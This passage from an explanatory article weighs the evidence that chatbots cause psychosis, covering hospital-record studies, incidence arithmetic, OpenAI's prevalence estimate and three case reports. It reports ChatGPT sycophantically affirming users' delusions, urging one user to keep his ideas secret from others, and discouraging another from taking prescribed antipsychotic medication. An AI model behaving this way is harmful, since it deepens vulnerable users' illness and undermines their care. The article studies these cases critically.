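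These numbers cannot show that harm is more common than benefit. Staff have more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with a letter. The assessors also defined potential harm broadly enough to include delusions about chatbots, so a patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him could count even if its replies had no effect on him.

Olsen and colleagues wrote that the notes are "by no means" evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. They still concluded that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period. Østergaard told Aarhus University that greater staff awareness of the technology probably explained part of the increase in potentially harmful cases.

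### The Vanderbilt records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues, including Sheffield, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, the group they call "AI psychosis". They rated the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), an object in six and a catalyst in three. One case fitted none of the four roles.

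The researchers found no cases in which the chatbot acted as a co-author, perhaps because they read clinicians' notes, which seldom show how a story grew over hundreds of messages the way a chat log can. Two raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83.3% of cases, but nobody has validated the rating system clinically.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with only 3 of the 17 patients who had used AI neutrally and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. According to Sheffield, people also look for explanations during this phase. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions about their recent lives.

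The 17 first-episode cases and 18 amplifier cases total 35, but there were only 28 patients, so at least seven were in both groups. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which someone in a first episode would not normally have. The Vanderbilt team required only that symptoms were already present. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* similarly describes an amplifier as reinforcing prodromal symptoms, the milder signs that can precede a full episode. "Amplifier" therefore often describes a chatbot's effect on an illness that is just emerging.

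In patients with prodromal symptoms, the difference between amplifier and catalyst is small, because these symptoms make a psychotic disorder more likely but do not always lead to one. Suppose a young man with vague suspicions becomes psychotic after using a chatbot. If his suspicions would have faded without the chatbot, it caused his psychosis, even though a rater would correctly call it an amplifier because the suspicions came first. The low number of catalyst cases is therefore weaker evidence against causation than it seems.

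The study offers less support for de novo psychosis, because people having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one, although the records may include drugs prescribed during the episode.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But that period covers more than half of the study, so it would have included about 16 cases even at a constant rate, and chatbot use was growing. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show causation. They were less careful in their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, where they concluded that AI "most often exacerbated an existing condition". In the published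 article, they say that AI "may amplify" symptoms, which is as much as the notes can support.

### Why there is still no rate

An incidence rate is the number of new cases in a given period among the people who could have become cases. Neither team can calculate one for chatbots because neither knows how many patients used them. Staff did not ask every patient, and a keyword search finds only what they wrote down. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg", and many have surely gone unrecorded. But some of the recorded patients may have become just as ill without a chatbot, so chatbots could have harmed more or fewer people than were counted.

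The Vanderbilt team calculated that its 28 cases made up 0.013% of patients, and said that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made them worse, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs in a single week, whatever the cause. OpenAI's estimate amounts to about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but many people in a population that large would be psychotic or manic in any given week even without chatbots.

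## What can individual cases show?

The first evidence for AI-associated delusions came from newspapers and from relatives who wrote to Østergaard. These accounts are good evidence that some people lose touch with reality while using a chatbot heavily. If the person kept the conversation, the accounts can also show what the chatbot said, and anyone with the transcript can check it. In the *New York Times* story about Torres, the Manhattan accountant, ChatGPT told him "This world wasn't built for you" and "You're waking up" (reprinted in Longreads, 2025).

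The story also says that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, a claim that is much harder to check. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) list factors that a careful clinical history might reveal in people the press describes as previously healthy, including an undiagnosed mild mood disorder, a relative with psychosis, a recent trauma, lost sleep, cannabis, prescription stimulants and even caffeine. A person may not know that some of these matter, or may not want to tell a reporter about them. Augustin and colleagues add that most reported cases had no structured psychiatric assessment, so some of the beliefs may have fallen short of delusions.

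In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases, most of them suicides rather than psychosis. In 38 articles, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown, and only four articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened. The team recorded the type of evidence for 61 articles, of which 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical records.

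Journalists also choose which cases to report, and they are more likely to report a death that leads to a lawsuit than a user who discusses a strange idea with ChatGPT for a week and then drops it. Forty-two of the articles mentioned a lawsuit. Press stories therefore cannot show how often heavy users come to harm.

### How many cases would coincidence produce?

Some people would become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year. The studies predate ChatGPT, so chatbots like it cannot have affected the rate. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion. If a billion people fell ill at the pooled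 rate, the number of first episodes among them each year would be:

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000

That is about 5,100 a week, with no contribution from ChatGPT.

The estimate is rough. Given the margin of error in Jongsma and colleagues' rate, the total could be anywhere from 220,000 to 317,000, and most of their studies were European. Some ChatGPT users are younger than 18 or older than 64. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI may count people with several accounts or devices more than once. But even half as many users would have 133,000 first episodes a year.

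Most of these people would not have been confiding in ChatGPT when they fell ill. But if one user in 100 spends hours a day with it, those 10 million people would have about 2,660 first episodes a year at the same rate, far more than the number of cases newspapers have reported. The true number would probably be higher, since people at risk of psychosis seem to use chatbots more heavily. A person becoming psychotic during a period of heavy chatbot use is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

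The same arithmetic limits what sceptics can conclude. If ChatGPT raised the rate among its users by 5%, it would cause 13,300 additional first episodes a year. That would be a serious harm, but it is well within the uncertainty of the estimate. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients a year would see 105. Torous expected a wave of patients that never came, which is evidence against a very large effect but not against one of this size.

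### Why OpenAI's 0.07% does not settle it

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 137 times the share of people who would have a first episode in any given week at the pooled rate (about 0.0005%), but the two figures count different things. Someone who is manic for two months could appear in OpenAI's figure every week, as could someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years, whereas Jongsma and colleagues count only the start of the illness.

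The figure also includes false alarms. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where the estimate appeared, that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases. A made-up example shows how much this matters when the condition is rare. Suppose 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300 people. The total is then about 700 in a million, or 0.07%, and more than 40% of those flagged are false alarms.

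Even a perfect detector would not show whether chatting led to the symptoms or the symptoms led to the chatting. It would count a user who was already manic when he opened ChatGPT the same as one who became manic over weeks of chatting. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to check their past conversations for when the signs began. It would then need to check whether similar users who chatted less, or with a less agreeable model, stayed well more often.

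OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. A subsequent fall in the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania would be some evidence that the replies affect people's health. But the figure for that share, 0.07%, is a single estimate, and OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with it.

### Two patients with other likely causes

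Clinicians have since published the kind of case reports Østergaard asked for. Three of these reports drew on the patient's chat log, which the studies of hospital records lacked.

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But as she kept asking through another sleepless night, it said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the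 edge of something." Hours later she was in hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother.

She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep again while travelling, she had another episode, with the same belief about her brother.

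Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form. They acknowledge that the second set arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests that its role may have been more coincidental than causal. She had taken the stimulant and lost sleep both times, but ChatGPT strongly encouraged her delusions only the first time. However, she had just stopped her antipsychotic before the second episode, and the first may have left her with a belief that could return without further encouragement.

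*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He also had gambling debts and stress at work. The ChatGPT conversation he gave his doctors began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

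Their report gives better evidence of a different harm. In the log, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it and told them that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. He accepted the drug after he was admitted. There is a good case that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment, whatever made him ill.

Even this log may be incomplete. Shah and Morrin saw no request for ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they note that he could have made one in a chat they did not see.

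### The Danish student

Both of those patients had taken a drug that can bring on psychosis, and both had lost a lot of sleep. The Danish man in the August 2026 case report had apparently done neither. He was in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. He was finishing a master's thesis and had previously used ChatGPT for everyday tasks.

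About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me", he said later. He began writing to it much more, at first for advice on self-development. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd", rooted in a force as old as the universe. The United States had just imposed tariffs, and he believed that the movement could protect Europe by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them to news events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

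His family first noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He saw a psychologist a few times and seemed to improve slightly, then got worse. Believing that something major was about to happen on the markets, he spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. A few days later he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he compared himself to Winston Churchill.

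He agreed to enter a closed ward, but there he became agitated, threw water at a doctor and wanted to leave. The staff detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. Over the next few days his delusions seemed to fade, although he was still writing to ChatGPT, which continued to confirm them. On the fifth day he left at his own request and against medical advice, with a prescription for olanzapine, which he never took.

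Three weeks later his doctors found no delusions, and he recognised that he had been psychotic. For a time he felt fragile and doubted himself. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time. By then he had read the newspaper article on chatbots and delusions and contacted its author. His psychiatrist had also read the whole chat log and settled on mania because it showed how grandiose the patient's beliefs had been, after earlier considering another short-lived psychotic disorder.

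### Did ChatGPT cause his mania?

The order of events supports a causal role for the chatbot. If he uploaded the diary three months before admission and the delusions formed over the next four weeks, they were in place about two months before admission, around the time his family noticed the change. Uploading 200 pages of a diary could itself have been an early sign of mania, but the case report describes his first exchanges as ordinary and reflective.

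The log is stronger evidence than the timing. Coincidence could explain why he fell ill during a period of heavy chatbot use, but not why ChatGPT's replies repeatedly affirmed his delusions. The replies also encouraged secrecy, which may have kept him from people who would have disagreed. However, the psychiatrist who read the log already knew that he had fallen ill, and Østergaard, the co-author, had proposed the hypothesis that the case seemed to confirm. A stricter test would be to give clinicians the early conversations of many heavy users and see whether they could identify those who later fell ill.

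The report also makes two common explanations, sleep loss and drug use, less likely. A smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family remembered him sleeping less on the trip. If the watch was right, ChatGPT did not make him manic by keeping him awake, which is one of the mechanisms Østergaard has proposed. The man used no drugs apart from a little alcohol, but the blood tests in the report do not include a drug screen, so this seems to rest on what he and his family said.

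However, he was under severe strain. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. The report's claim that little predisposed him to delusions fits his medical history, but it understates how much was going wrong in his life.

He was also at an age when mania often first appears. Taylor, a psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, lists age among the factors that can make someone prone to psychosis. The lack of an earlier episode is therefore weaker evidence of low risk in a man in his twenties than in a man of 50, who has passed the years of highest risk.

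The newspaper article may have persuaded him that ChatGPT was decisive in his illness. It cannot have given him the idea of a connection, because he told the emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, and the log was written before the article. The article also affected which case reached the medical literature. The newspaper had looked for Danes with such delusions and found none, and he came forward because his story fitted. Other Danes may have had a first episode during heavy chatbot use, seen no connection, and never been written about.

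When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they check whether the reaction fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. None of the three cases tests ChatGPT's effect this clearly. Shah and Morrin's patient improved after his family and doctors kept him away from ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping again and taking olanzapine. The woman relapsed after going back to ChatGPT, but she had also restarted a stimulant and lost sleep. The Danish man seemed to improve while he was still using ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that it was keeping him ill.

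He later said, however, that he was still psychotic when he left hospital and had known what to say to get out. If so, his improvement on the ward was partly an act and is weaker evidence in ChatGPT's favour. It would help to know when he stopped discussing these ideas with ChatGPT and whether he recovered soon afterwards, but the report does not include this information.

Østergaard and his co-author agree with the patient that ChatGPT helped cause his illness, though they concede that they cannot know how he would have fared without it. The patient granted that "several factors were in play", but he was sure that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is fairly good, because it helped build the story of the Herd and kept confirming it. His claim that he would have stayed well has much weaker support, since under the same strain he might have become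 manic anyway, with different delusions.

Seven months is too short to separate these possibilities, but longer follow-up would help. If he has another manic episode without a chatbot, he probably has bipolar disorder, and ChatGPT may only have triggered or shaped its first episode. If he stays well for many years, including through other periods of severe stress, it will be more plausible that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT.
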